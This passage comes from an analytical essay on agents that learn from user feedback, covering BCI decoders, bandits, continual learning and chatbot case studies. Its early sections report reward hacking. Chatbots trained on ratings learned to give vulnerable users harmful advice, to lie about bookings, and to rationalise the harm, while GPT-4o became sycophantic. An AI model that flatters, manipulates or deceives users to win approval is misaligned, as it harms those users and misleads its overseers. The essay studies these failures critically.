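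The model does need a reliable way to tell vulnerable users from the rest. With these ratings, encouragement earns a higher average rating only if more than half of the people who fit some description are vulnerable. When vulnerable people make up 2% of users, the description must be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The experiment made the groups easy to tell apart because the researchers had a language model write a background for each user, portraying the vulnerable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. The result held when the backgrounds didn't call the vulnerable users gullible, but the two groups still had to differ in some way that the model could detect. The clues would usually be weaker in a single real conversation, though a chatbot that remembers months of conversations might have plenty.

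Paid annotators are safer in this respect because a model usually has no information about who will rate it. They can still make mistakes that a model learns to exploit. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

Two remedies had disappointing results. The first, mixing in data from ordinary safety training, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy was working.

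The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began gently discouraging people from making them instead. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the flagrant cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones the filter missed.

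Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often detected no change even in the worst models. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored the same as it had before training, probably because a general test contains few people who resemble those users. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, though they found that a language model acting as judge could miss the subtler behaviour there too.

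When the trained therapy model was prompted to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Written reasoning doesn't always match what produces an answer, so this is weak evidence about why the model gives that advice. But the result does suggest that asking such a model to think first won't solve the problem.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether real people give feedback like the simulated users did. The researchers wrote those users to be exploitable, and they describe the risky-advice setting as unrealistic. The experiments provide strong evidence about what training does once such feedback exists, but very little evidence about how common it is. The users in these experiments were also mostly victims, whereas *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies deliberate attacks. It shows that a small amount of malicious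 feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder case occurred in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that its replies were too focused on pleasing the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

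In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a more detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. One change gave reinforcement learning an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had already used to shape its models. The company believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

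This account is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no test that removed only the thumbs data. It also said that users' saved memories could worsen sycophancy in some cases. The thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

OpenAI's failure to notice the problem in time is better documented. Before release, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users' ratings over the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

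The episode partly supports Cursor's claim, because feedback from live users was part of what OpenAI was monitoring that weekend and helped expose the problem. But users' reactions had also helped cause the problem, and OpenAI had counted their approval in the A/B test as a reason to go ahead. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over its testers' concerns even when the A/B results look good.

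### Hearts and goodbyes

OpenAI changed several things at once, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that changed only one. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They produced three chatbots that differed only in the weight of the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and assigned users to them at random.

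| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The evidence that hearts rose is strong. Each version answered at least a million prompts, and chance alone would very rarely produce a 28% difference (p is about 4 in a billion). The evidence that helpfulness fell is less direct because it comes from a model's scores on test prompts, but it fits OpenAI's explanation that an added reward for pleasing users can weaken the other rewards. Safety scores also fell somewhat, perhaps because people rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one.

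People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The reward model learned that goodbyes predict hearts, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. With the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye at every turn when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Out of a million replies, the most heavily trained chatbot received about 280 more hearts than the untrained one and said "bye" about 21,000 more times. Most of those extra goodbyes evidently earned no hearts, though the chatbot's more cheerful tone may have earned some.

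The hearts kept increasing while the chatbot cut conversations short, so in this case the users' reactions did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by reading replies and counting words.

After training models to predict thumbs-up reactions, Nie and colleagues decided that the reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward for the character chatbots. People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it led to an answer they liked, so the reward favoured long answers over questions. Composer's reward had instead produced too many questions, and neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

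Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies, but even this could go wrong. For the twelfth of their 15 versions, a reward model trained on conversations with real users scored the new chatbot's replies higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Engagement fell by 2.9% among real users who tried the new version. The team then set a rule that no new version should win more than 65% of such comparisons.

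Of these cases, this one best supports Cursor's claim, because people's behaviour revealed a fault that the reward had hidden. The company found the fault because it measured engagement separately and compared the new chatbot with the old one in a randomised test.

Nie and colleagues also found a feedback loop that doesn't depend on users' reactions. They hid all emojis from the reward model, so that it couldn't reward them, and trained the chatbot on continuing real conversations. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the earlier turns of those conversations contained emojis and the chatbot copied and amplified them. A chatbot's old style can therefore return in a later version that is trained on its logged conversations.

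### What these projects measured about their users

None of these projects measured what the same people wanted, believed or could do before and after a model had adapted to them. The simulated users in OpenClaw-RL could not change their preferences. Williams and colleagues' simulated smokers did change their ratings after taking the chatbot's advice, but only because the researchers had written them to do so. Cursor counted accepted suggestions, surviving edits and complaints. OpenAI looked at ratings and patterns of use, and admitted that it had neglected how users' interactions with the model develop.

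Han and colleagues checked whether new users' early reactions were associated with later use. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone inclined to like chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, so the results don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. People may also keep using a chatbot without benefiting from it.

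Meta's character chatbots had the most extensive live tests. Each test lasted a week and measured how regularly people used the chatbot and how much its users engaged with it. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on their predecessors, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second. Some habits can form within a week, and the tests could not separate their effect from that of a better chatbot. People can also use a chatbot more because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop.

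The Meta data contain one sign of drift. A reward model that Nie and colleagues trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted choices from that batch with 72.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 56–58% on the next three batches, up to the end of December, where guessing would give 50%. For choices made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50–51%. Without updates, a reward model would thus have been almost useless for live chats within a month.

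That was probably because the conversations had changed, rather than the annotators' taste. The company kept releasing new chatbots, and people were talking to them about different things. The annotators' guidelines stayed nearly constant, and a model trained on all the batches predicted the September choices as well as the first model had. If the annotators had come to prefer what they used to reject, it would have been hard to fit both periods with one model.

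## How can a better agent be told from a person who has adapted?

People may rate an agent more highly than they used to because its policy has improved, because they have learned to work around its faults, or because they have come to expect less. Suppose the robot vacuum's owner rates each week's cleaning out of 10. The rating equals the quality of the vacuum's work, plus whatever the owner does to help, minus the owner's standard. The table gives invented values for weeks 1, 5 and 9.

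| Explanation | Vacuum's work | Owner's help | Owner's standard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | 7, 8, 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 6, 7 |
| The owner learned to help | 7, 7, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 5, 6, 7 |
| The owner's standard fell | 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 6, 7 |

A person might help the vacuum by lifting chairs and moving cables before it starts. The training log contains only the ratings, so collecting more of them wouldn't show whether the vacuum had improved or the person had adapted.

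### Estimates from inside the loop

Researchers can often record more than ratings. In the forearm experiment, Madduri and colleagues treated changes in their estimate of each person's responses as signs that the person was adapting. In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Waggoner (2026) argues that such estimates describe the person and the machine together rather than the person's adaptation alone.

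The estimate comes from linear regression. Over a short window in which the decoder stays fixed, the software finds the matrix E that brings E·x closest to u, where x is what the person sees and u is their muscle activity. But the decoder affects where the cursor goes, and therefore which errors the person sees, so a new decoder can change the estimate even if the person keeps following the same rule.

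For example, suppose someone pushes with 1 unit of force for each centimetre of error, but never with more than 2 units. With a poor decoder, the errors are about 4 cm, so the person pushes with 2 units and the regression gives a response of 0.5 units per centimetre. Once the decoder improves, the errors shrink to 1 cm and the estimate rises to 1. The person seems to have become twice as responsive but hasn't changed. The limit on force causes this, since a strictly proportional response would give the same estimate at every error size.

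Waggoner's proof concerns the opposite mistake, in which the person changes but the estimate doesn't. It compares someone who always follows the rule E* with someone who follows E* + Δ, where Δ varies so that its effects cancel within each window:

Σ Δ x xᵀ = 0.

The regression returns E* for both people, so someone who overreacts in the first half of a window and underreacts in the second could look perfectly steady. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in practice, so the proof shows that the method can fail, not that it failed in the forearm experiment. The finding that people's tracking improved more with the slow decoder doesn't depend on these estimates, and Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings affected the joint system.

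Waggoner suggests three ways to identify the person's part. Designers could add random changes to the decoder, independent of everything else in the loop, so that what the person sees varies for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. They could model the person's hidden state and restrict how it may change. Or they could run longer experiments and reset the decoder less often, to separate passing adjustments from lasting ones. Random changes alone would not reveal adaptation that cancels within a window. Assuming a limit on how fast people can change would rule out such cases, but the answer would then depend on that limit being right.

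### Higher accuracy without more skill

A brain-computer interface study gives a clear case of performance rising without the person becoming more skilled. In *Context-aware adaptive spelling in motor imagery BCI* (Perdikis, Leeb and Millán, 2016), ten able-bodied people spelled words by imagining movements. A classifier sorted their brain signals into commands and adapted as they spelled, with help from a language model.

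Decoding accuracy rose for most of the ten people because the classifier fitted them better. On average, their brain patterns for the different imagined movements became harder to tell apart, so the rise was not evidence that they had learned to produce clearer signals.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a signal averages 2 when a person imagines a left-hand movement and 4 when they imagine a right-hand movement, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a badly placed cutoff at 4, the classifier gets 74% of commands right. Later the averages move closer together, to 2.2 and 3.8, but the classifier has moved its cutoff to 3 and gets 79% right.

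The result also doesn't show that the adaptive classifier made people worse, since tiredness could have blurred their signals. Perdikis and colleagues conclude that this kind of adaptation can save recalibration time but is less efficient for training users. Their experiment also suggests measuring the person's signals before the machine interprets them, as a precaution.

### Swapping the policy or the person

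An experimenter can tell the explanations apart by changing only the agent or only the person. The next table applies three tests to the invented household in week 9. The new owner gives no help and has a standard of 2.

| Test in week 9 | Policy improved | Owner learned to help | Standard fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same owner rates the week 1 policy | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| A new owner rates the current policy | 7 | 5 | 5 |
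| Somebody measures how clean the floor is | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Swapping either the policy or the owner shows whether the policy improved, but not whether the owner is helping or has lowered their standard. An outside measure of the floor can distinguish those two causes, so an experimenter who suspects all three needs both the measure and a swap.

If a vacuum goes back to its old policy after two months on a better one, its owner may find the old policy worse than they did at first, which would exaggerate the improvement. They may also have lost the habits that made the old policy bearable. Short trials in random order, without telling the owner which policy is running, would reduce the first problem but would not restore the lost habits.

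Freezing the policy from the start shows how much ratings change because of the person or the surroundings, since the agent never learns. Ratings can fall as well as rise. In *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), 12 people typed by looking at one of eight words on a screen while a webcam filmed their eyes. They pressed backspace when the software picked the wrong word, and X2T learned from this. The frozen interface became less accurate during the session, possibly because people moved their heads and the lighting changed. X2T roughly kept its initial accuracy, and 10 of the 12 people did better with it than with the frozen interface. A before-and-after comparison of X2T alone would have missed most of this benefit.

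An experimenter can also hold a person's behaviour fixed by replaying recordings of it. Gao and colleagues trained and tested X2T on images of people using the frozen interface. It did worse than on images of the same people using X2T, which suggests that they had adapted. The frozen interface also did worse than X2T on the X2T images, and the researchers conclude that people had adapted specifically to X2T instead of just becoming easier to interpret. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because X2T should beat a frozen interface on images it has learned from. Posture and lighting may also have differed between the two sets of recordings.

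### How much credit goes to each side?

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, swapped both prompts and models on a much larger scale. They asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts each at reproducing a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. Each person was randomly assigned a version of the generator, without knowing which. The versions included DALL-E 2 and the newer DALL-E 3. Weeks later, the researchers ran the prompts from those two groups through both models. The table shows the change in average similarity to the target, compared with the DALL-E 2 group's prompts run on DALL-E 2.

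| Prompts | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the total gain to the new model and half to people adapting their prompts. People with the new model wrote 24% longer prompts, but those prompts gave no significant benefit on the old model (p = 0.56).

The even split depends on the order of the calculation. If the prompts change first and the model second, the prompts contribute 0.0020 and the model 0.0144, or about 12% and 88%. Of the total gain, 0.0060 appears only when both change, and the data can't show how much of that to attribute to each. The experiment is good evidence that people's adaptation mattered, since new prompts beat old ones on the new model (p = 0.024), but "half" is one of several defensible figures. The models never learned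 from the participants, so only the people adapted.

Replay works here because a prompt can be run again on another model. An owner's rating can't be reused for the new response, because it refers to what the owner saw at the time.

### Fresh users and random timing

Testing the current policy with a new person keeps the first person's habits and expectations from affecting the result. This works best when an agent learns one policy for everybody, because a policy tailored to one person can seem useless to another even if it works well for the first. In another test, Gao and colleagues simulated typing with handwriting samples from 60 people. An interface trained on one person's handwriting recognized that person's characters with 99.5% accuracy, but three other people's with only 1.7–3.3%.

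Companies can measure how people adapt by randomly choosing when users get a new version, then comparing new users of it with long-term ones. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe a design from researchers at Google that randomly divides users into three groups. One keeps the old version, another gets the new version at once, and the third switches to it later. After that switch, two groups use the same version in the same week and differ only in how long they have had it. If the long-term users click 12 times a day and the newly switched ones 15 times, familiarity has reduced clicking by 3 clicks a day. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied such changes in how readily people interact with the adverts on Google's search page.

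An ordinary A/B test, like Cursor's, has no group that switches later, so it can't separate a better version from one that people haven't got used to yet. Looking only at long-term users can also mislead. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that the people who have used a new version on the most days are probably the most loyal, and may have liked it more from the start. Their method avoids the extra group by tracking how the gap between the old and new versions changes over time. It needs fewer resources and has more statistical power, but a seasonal change in the gap can look like learning.

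The design needs changes for an agent that keeps learning. If it adapts to each user separately, the two groups no longer have the same version, so the company has to freeze a copy or give everyone the same updates. In a single household, the software could prepare an update every week and choose at random whether to install it immediately or a week later. Because the choice doesn't depend on the owner's mood or the season, a consistent difference in ratings between the two kinds of week would show that updates affect ratings. It wouldn't show whether the owner prefers the new behaviour or has just noticed a change. The effects of one update can also last into the next week, and a clear result from one household would take many weeks.

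### A measure outside the loop

Weighing the dust left on the floor would measure success independently of the owner's standard. The weight would also reflect any cleaning the owner did, so separating the vacuum's work from the owner's help would require a swap. And it would not show whether the owner minded the noise.

A measure can differ from the reward without being an outside measure. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a Microsoft News test that replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page rose by 4.7%. The increase in button clicks then shrank quickly from day to day. The researchers believe people had clicked in confusion, expecting the old button. Microsoft stopped the test early. Similarly, *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* warns that worse search results make people search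 more at first, before some give up on the search engine.

Gao and colleagues had a better measure because they told people which words to select and could count the correct selections. This works only when researchers set the goal. In ordinary use, a company could occasionally ask people to complete a task with a known answer, or check later whether a booking went through. It would have to keep these results out of training, since an agent rewarded for them could learn to exploit them too.

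### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Asking users is simpler than running an experiment. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a small grid. After each of five rounds, the software picked the pre-trained policy that best matched the corrections. One group got the update automatically, and the others watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

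Updates often failed to help. In the group that got them automatically, they improved performance on the board where people had given feedback in 74% of cases, but across a fixed set of 18 boards in only 65%. The board used to compare the two policies strongly affected how well people judged the updates. People made the right choice about only 42.0% of the updates that were harmful across the 18 boards when they saw the board they had just corrected, but were right 72.7% of the time when they saw a board chosen to bring out the difference between the policies.

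The statistical tests appear to treat each choice as independent although the same person made several, so the p-values are probably too small. A gap of 31 percentage points is still hard to dismiss as chance. Watching the familiar board misled people because an update can fix the mistake they pointed out and cause others elsewhere. Yet those who watched it rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55).

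The successful method relied on information that a household robot wouldn't have. The researchers used the scoring rule they had given participants to choose the contrasting board, but a robot would still be trying to learn its owner's rule. It could instead show situations where the two policies behave most differently, although some of those differences might not matter to the owner. Because the study's rule was fixed, participants' standards also had no reason to change. The study therefore shows that people can miss a harmful update even when they know exactly what counts as good.

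### Simulated trainers

A simulated trainer makes many of these tests easier to run. It can be in the same state when it rates an old and a new policy, start again with no memory of either, and repeat this thousands of times. The researcher also knows the trainer's preferences. But if those preferences never change, the experiment has ruled out in advance two of the three explanations for rising ratings. The agent may look reliable only because nobody could get used to it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their handwriting test, where the replayed users could not adapt and the software supplied every backspace without error.

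Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, put more effort than most into testing a system with simulated feedback. PREFER picks sentences from a product's reviews and has a language model turn them into a summary for a particular shopper. It describes the shopper's interests by weights on ten aspects of the reviews, which it finds by grouping similar sentences. After each summary it gets a score between 0 and 1, and it updates each weight by

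new weight ∝ old weight × exp(learning rate × (score − usual score) × aspect's share of the evidence).

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose there are only two aspects, scent and packaging, with equal weights, and 80% of the evidence concerns scent. If the score is 0.2 above usual and the learning rate is 1, the weight on scent rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

In the main tests, a simulated shopper had hidden weights on the same ten aspects and gave higher scores to summaries that matched them. In one test, PREFER learned from 100 rounds of feedback for each of ten shoppers. The researchers then froze what it had learned and tried it on 50 new products. The evidence it selected had a similarity of 0.742 to the shopper's true interests, against 0.513 for evidence selected without personalisation, so the learned profile was useful beyond the products used in training. However,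 the simulated shopper divided reviews into exactly the categories that PREFER used, which real shoppers may not do.

Roy and colleagues tried three sources of feedback that depended less on the learner's model, and compared PREFER with a version that never updated.

| Source of the score | Average score with learning | Gain over no learning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate part of one user's review history | 0.97 | 0.0016 (0.0014–0.0017) |
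| Aspects found by a different language encoder | 0.76 | 0.0047 (0.0037–0.0057) |
| GPT-5-mini playing five shoppers | 0.37 | 0.0223 (0.0019–0.0491) |

The first source still used PREFER's own aspects, and the learner's starting profile was already almost identical to the one used to judge it, so there was little to gain. The test with GPT-5-mini is the most independent, because the model was given the summaries but not PREFER's weights. In that test, the score was about 6% higher with learning than without it, though the interval for the gain reaches almost to zero. Together, the tests make it unlikely that PREFER's gains are limited to its own categories, but they give little reason to expect large gains.

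Roy and colleagues also simulated a shopper whose interests moved from one aspect to another. PREFER followed these changes with a delay, and followed them better when it sometimes chose sentences at random. But the researchers set the schedule of changes in advance, so the summaries the shopper received could not affect its interests. The simulation therefore tests whether an agent can follow a changing person, but not whether the agent is causing the change.

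In a separate study, 61 participants preferred summaries written for a given viewing scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. They gave no feedback for PREFER to learn from, so the study supports personalised summaries but doesn't test the online learning.

Simulated trainers could help check an experiment before real people take part. A researcher could simulate one trainer with fixed habits and standards, another who learns to help the agent, and a third whose standards fall, then run the planned analysis on all three. If the analysis reports a better policy for the trainer whose standards fell, the experiment needs another measurement.

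## Should a deployed agent keep learning, slow down or stop?

Once a robot vacuum cleans well, its maker can let it keep learning from the owner's taps, slow its learning or freeze its policy. Most companies freeze reinforcement learning agents after training and retrain them only when performance has fallen too far. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and argue that many agents should never stop learning.

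The argument applies under two conditions. The agent must be too limited, in computing power, memory or experience, to reach a policy that is best in every situation it will meet, and it must still receive a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. A checkers program that already plays perfectly doesn't meet the first condition and can stop learning. A robot vacuum meets it, because its world changes in all four of the ways that the paper lists. The vacuum's behaviour changes what its owner wants, its brushes wear out whatever it does, the family may decide that quiet matters more than dust, and they may get a puppy.

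One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed a program that matches drivers to riders and learns from the results as they come in. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matching problem the program has to solve next. According to Behdin and colleagues, drivers completed millions more rides a year and annual revenue rose by over $30 million. Lyft's researchers credit the program's ability to adapt. Comparing the program with a copy that had stopped learning would test that explanation directly, but Behdin and colleagues report no such comparison for Lyft or for Cursor Tab, their other commercial example.

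A completed ride is also a more reliable signal than a tap on a phone. Behdin and colleagues accept that their position holds only where the reward is trustworthy, and they contrast a Roomba in a factory full of instruments with one in a home, where feedback is sporadic at best. But they count clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, which seems too optimistic given that Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users responded to goodbyes with hearts.

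They also consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. They reply that fixed policies degrade as the world changes. That is true, but it doesn't make a learning agent safer, since engineers can learn little about next month's policy by testing today's. They concede that scheduled retraining is also continual learning, and their main objection is that people decide when it happens. But when the reward comes from people's reactions, that decision gives somebody a chance to notice that the reward has gone wrong.

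### A fixed machine and a person who learns

The best theoretical case for stopping comes from brain-computer interfaces. *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that the error depends on both the decoder and the user's encoder, which is how the user turns an intended movement into brain activity. Co-adaptation ends at some pair of encoder and decoder, whose error can't be lower than that of the best possible pair. A designer who can compute the best pair in advance can therefore install its decoder on the first day, never change it, and leave the user to learn the matching encoder.

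Co-adaptation can also get stuck at a worse combination of user behaviour and decoder. Suppose a person can signal a movement of variance 1 through either of two channels, one with noise of variance 1 and the other with noise of variance 0.1. The best decoder's mean squared error is noise/(1 + noise), which is 0.5 for the noisy channel and 0.09 for the clean one. If the person starts by using only the noisy channel, a decoder fitted to their behaviour ignores the clean one, so they have no reason to try it. A fixed decoder that reads only the clean channel gives them a reason to switch.

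Merel and colleagues tested the idea with four people and simulated brain signals. A camera tracked the people's movements, which drove six noisy signals, and a decoder turned those signals into sideways movement of a cursor. The researchers added more noise to the signals they expected natural movements to drive. In one set-up, raising and lowering the right hand gave a cleaner signal than moving it sideways. In nearly every case, people reached targets faster with the precomputed decoder than with one fitted to their natural movements. The main exceptions were two people whose natural movements drove a clean signal. All four used the precomputed decoder second, after more practice, but two other people who alternated between the decoders also did better with the precomputed one.

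This is decent evidence that people can learn an unnatural mapping within minutes. Both decoders were fixed, so it doesn't test fixed against adaptive decoders. That comparison rests on the proof, which assumes that the designer knows the user's goal, the noise in the signals and the limits on what the user can learn. It also assumes that the user is motivated and finds the best encoder, and that the signals don't drift. Merel and colleagues point out that adaptive decoders implicitly depend on many of the same assumptions. They also expect that a complete system will need to track slow changes. The webcam typing interface lost accuracy within a single session when it was frozen, which suggests that they are right.

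A vacuum's owner could learn a fixed set of commands in much the same way. But no designer can compute in advance when a particular owner will want the kitchen cleaned, so the vacuum has to learn that from feedback. The proof therefore supports fixing how a machine interprets people more strongly than it supports fixing what the machine tries to do for them.

### Lag and noise

How fast an agent should learn depends on how fast its target moves and how noisy the feedback is. Suppose the owner's ideal amount of cleaning rises by 0.01 units a round, and each piece of feedback equals that ideal plus a random error of variance 1. If the vacuum's learning rate is α, its distance from the ideal shrinks by a fraction α each round, grows by 0.01 and changes by α times the random error.

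The average lag settles where the shrinkage matches the growth, at 0.01/α. The variance v settles where v = (1 − α)²v + α², which gives v = α/(2 − α). The mean squared error is therefore

(0.01/α)² + α/(2 − α).

The error is about 0.26 at a learning rate of 0.02, nearly all of it from lag, and about 0.33 at a rate of 0.5, nearly all of it from noise. It is only 0.06 at a rate of 0.1, and a learning rate of about 0.07 works best. Müller and colleagues also found that middling rates worked best with adaptive cursors.

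If the ideal doesn't move, the vacuum should learn more and more slowly until it has almost stopped. If the ideal moves ten times as fast, the best learning rate rises to about 0.31. In either case, freezing works well for a while. For about 25 rounds, a vacuum that started exactly right and never updated would have a smaller error than one learning at 0.1. After that, the frozen vacuum would fall further and further behind.

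### When the vacuum moves the target

The calculation treats the drift of 0.01 as a property of the owner. If the vacuum causes the drift, changing the learning rate also changes how fast the ideal moves.

Suppose the owner gets used to whatever the vacuum does and comes to want slightly more. Each round, the owner's ideal level moves a tenth of the way towards a point 0.2 above the vacuum's current level. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ideal again rises by 0.01 a round on average, so a designer looking only at the trend would see the same drift as before.

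| Learning rate | Error if the ideal drifts by itself | Error if the vacuum causes the drift | Rise in the ideal per 100 rounds, if the vacuum causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | Keeps growing | 0.04 | Stops after 0.2 in total |
| 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.7 |

By the first calculation, lowering the vacuum's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.02 would quadruple the error. In the second case, it slightly reduces the error and cuts the owner's drift by two thirds. As in the earlier rating example, the error can be small even when the vacuum has moved the owner far from where they began.

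Ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish drift caused by a model's own predictions from drift with other causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector for the first kind and tests it on generated data and on three datasets with such drift added, so its value with real people is still unknown. A company with many customers could also randomly assign learning rates to the vacuums in different households. If tastes change faster among owners of fast-learning vacuums, the vacuums are at least part of the cause.

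### Forgetting old feedback

The vacuum's update already gives older feedback less weight. At a learning rate of 0.1, feedback from ten rounds ago counts about 35% as much as the latest. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies the same principle to language models trained on people's choices between two answers, with each choice's weight falling exponentially with age.

*LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) uses recent data to keep up with a person who is learning to read an interface. Suppose the interface has the location of someone's lost phone and can communicate only by changing the brightness of two strips of lights. It learns a model of how the person reacts to the lights, and chooses patterns that should make them move differently for different locations. It isn't given the person's goal of reaching the phone, so it would score just as well by its own measure if they always walked the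 opposite way. If that happens, the person has to notice and reverse their interpretation of the lights. Since such changes make old reactions misleading, the interface samples the newest data exponentially more often than the oldest.

Eleven people tried LIMIT with lights, musical notes and inflatable pads on a robot arm. The rival method adjusted its signals to maximise people's scores, which LIMIT never received. With the lights, people finished significantly closer to the target under LIMIT. With the notes and the pads, their final error was not significantly different, but they took less time and a shorter path. Each person made several attempts (110 in total with the lights), but the statistical tests treat every attempt as independent, so they overstate the certainty. Christie and Losey also didn't give people a version of LIMIT that weighted all data equally, so the study can't show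 how much the emphasis on recent data helped.

Most of the theory of forgetting concerns bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly picks from several options and learns only about those it tries. A sliding window keeps the latest results and drops the rest. With the self-drifting owner, averaging the last 20 pieces of feedback gives an error of about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for the last 4 and 0.27 for the last 100. The best length varies from problem to problem, as *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) also finds. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that for one standard algorithm, no window length gives the slowest achievable growth in worst-case losses, even if the rewards change at most once. This is because short windows keep discarding useful results and long ones can preserve misleading ones.

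Forgetting can still be much better than ignoring drift. In simulations with drifting conditions and user preferences, *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) reports about a tenth of the best competing method's losses. But the competing methods ignored both the preferences and the drift, so discounting old data may account for only part of the gain.

These methods also tend to assume plenty of data. The baselines in *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) include a window of 200 results and a discount of 0.995 a round, which gives a memory of similar length. A busy website collects 200 results in moments, but a vacuum with one rating an evening needs more than six months. The paper's own method instead estimates the drift and corrects for it. If an owner's ideal were known to be rising by 0.01 a round, the vacuum could add that amount each round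 and remove the lag. But if the ideal stopped rising and the correction continued, a vacuum with a learning rate of 0.02 would end up 0.5 too high. The decoder that anticipated its user's learning had the same weakness.

Change detection keeps all the data until there is evidence of a shift, then starts again. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes an algorithm that learns from comparisons between two options. After an initial learning period, it repeatedly compares the best option so far with each alternative and resets if the results change. Small changes are hard to detect. Suppose an owner used to prefer cleaning at eight to cleaning at dawn in 70% of comparisons. If that fell to 30%, about 11 comparisons before the change and 11 after would make the difference twice its standard error. If it fell only to 60%, the vacuum would need about 180 of each. Detection therefore works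 better for sudden, large changes, such as those after a baby arrives, than for a preference that drifts by 0.01 a round.

### Reviewed batches and reference policies

Engineers can also limit how often the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on systems that interact with people, such as phone apps that learn when to send a health prompt. It describes a cycle in which the agent learns while in use, people analyse the data and revise the algorithm, and the revised agent goes back into use. Experimenting on users is risky here because someone who gets too many badly timed prompts may delete the app.

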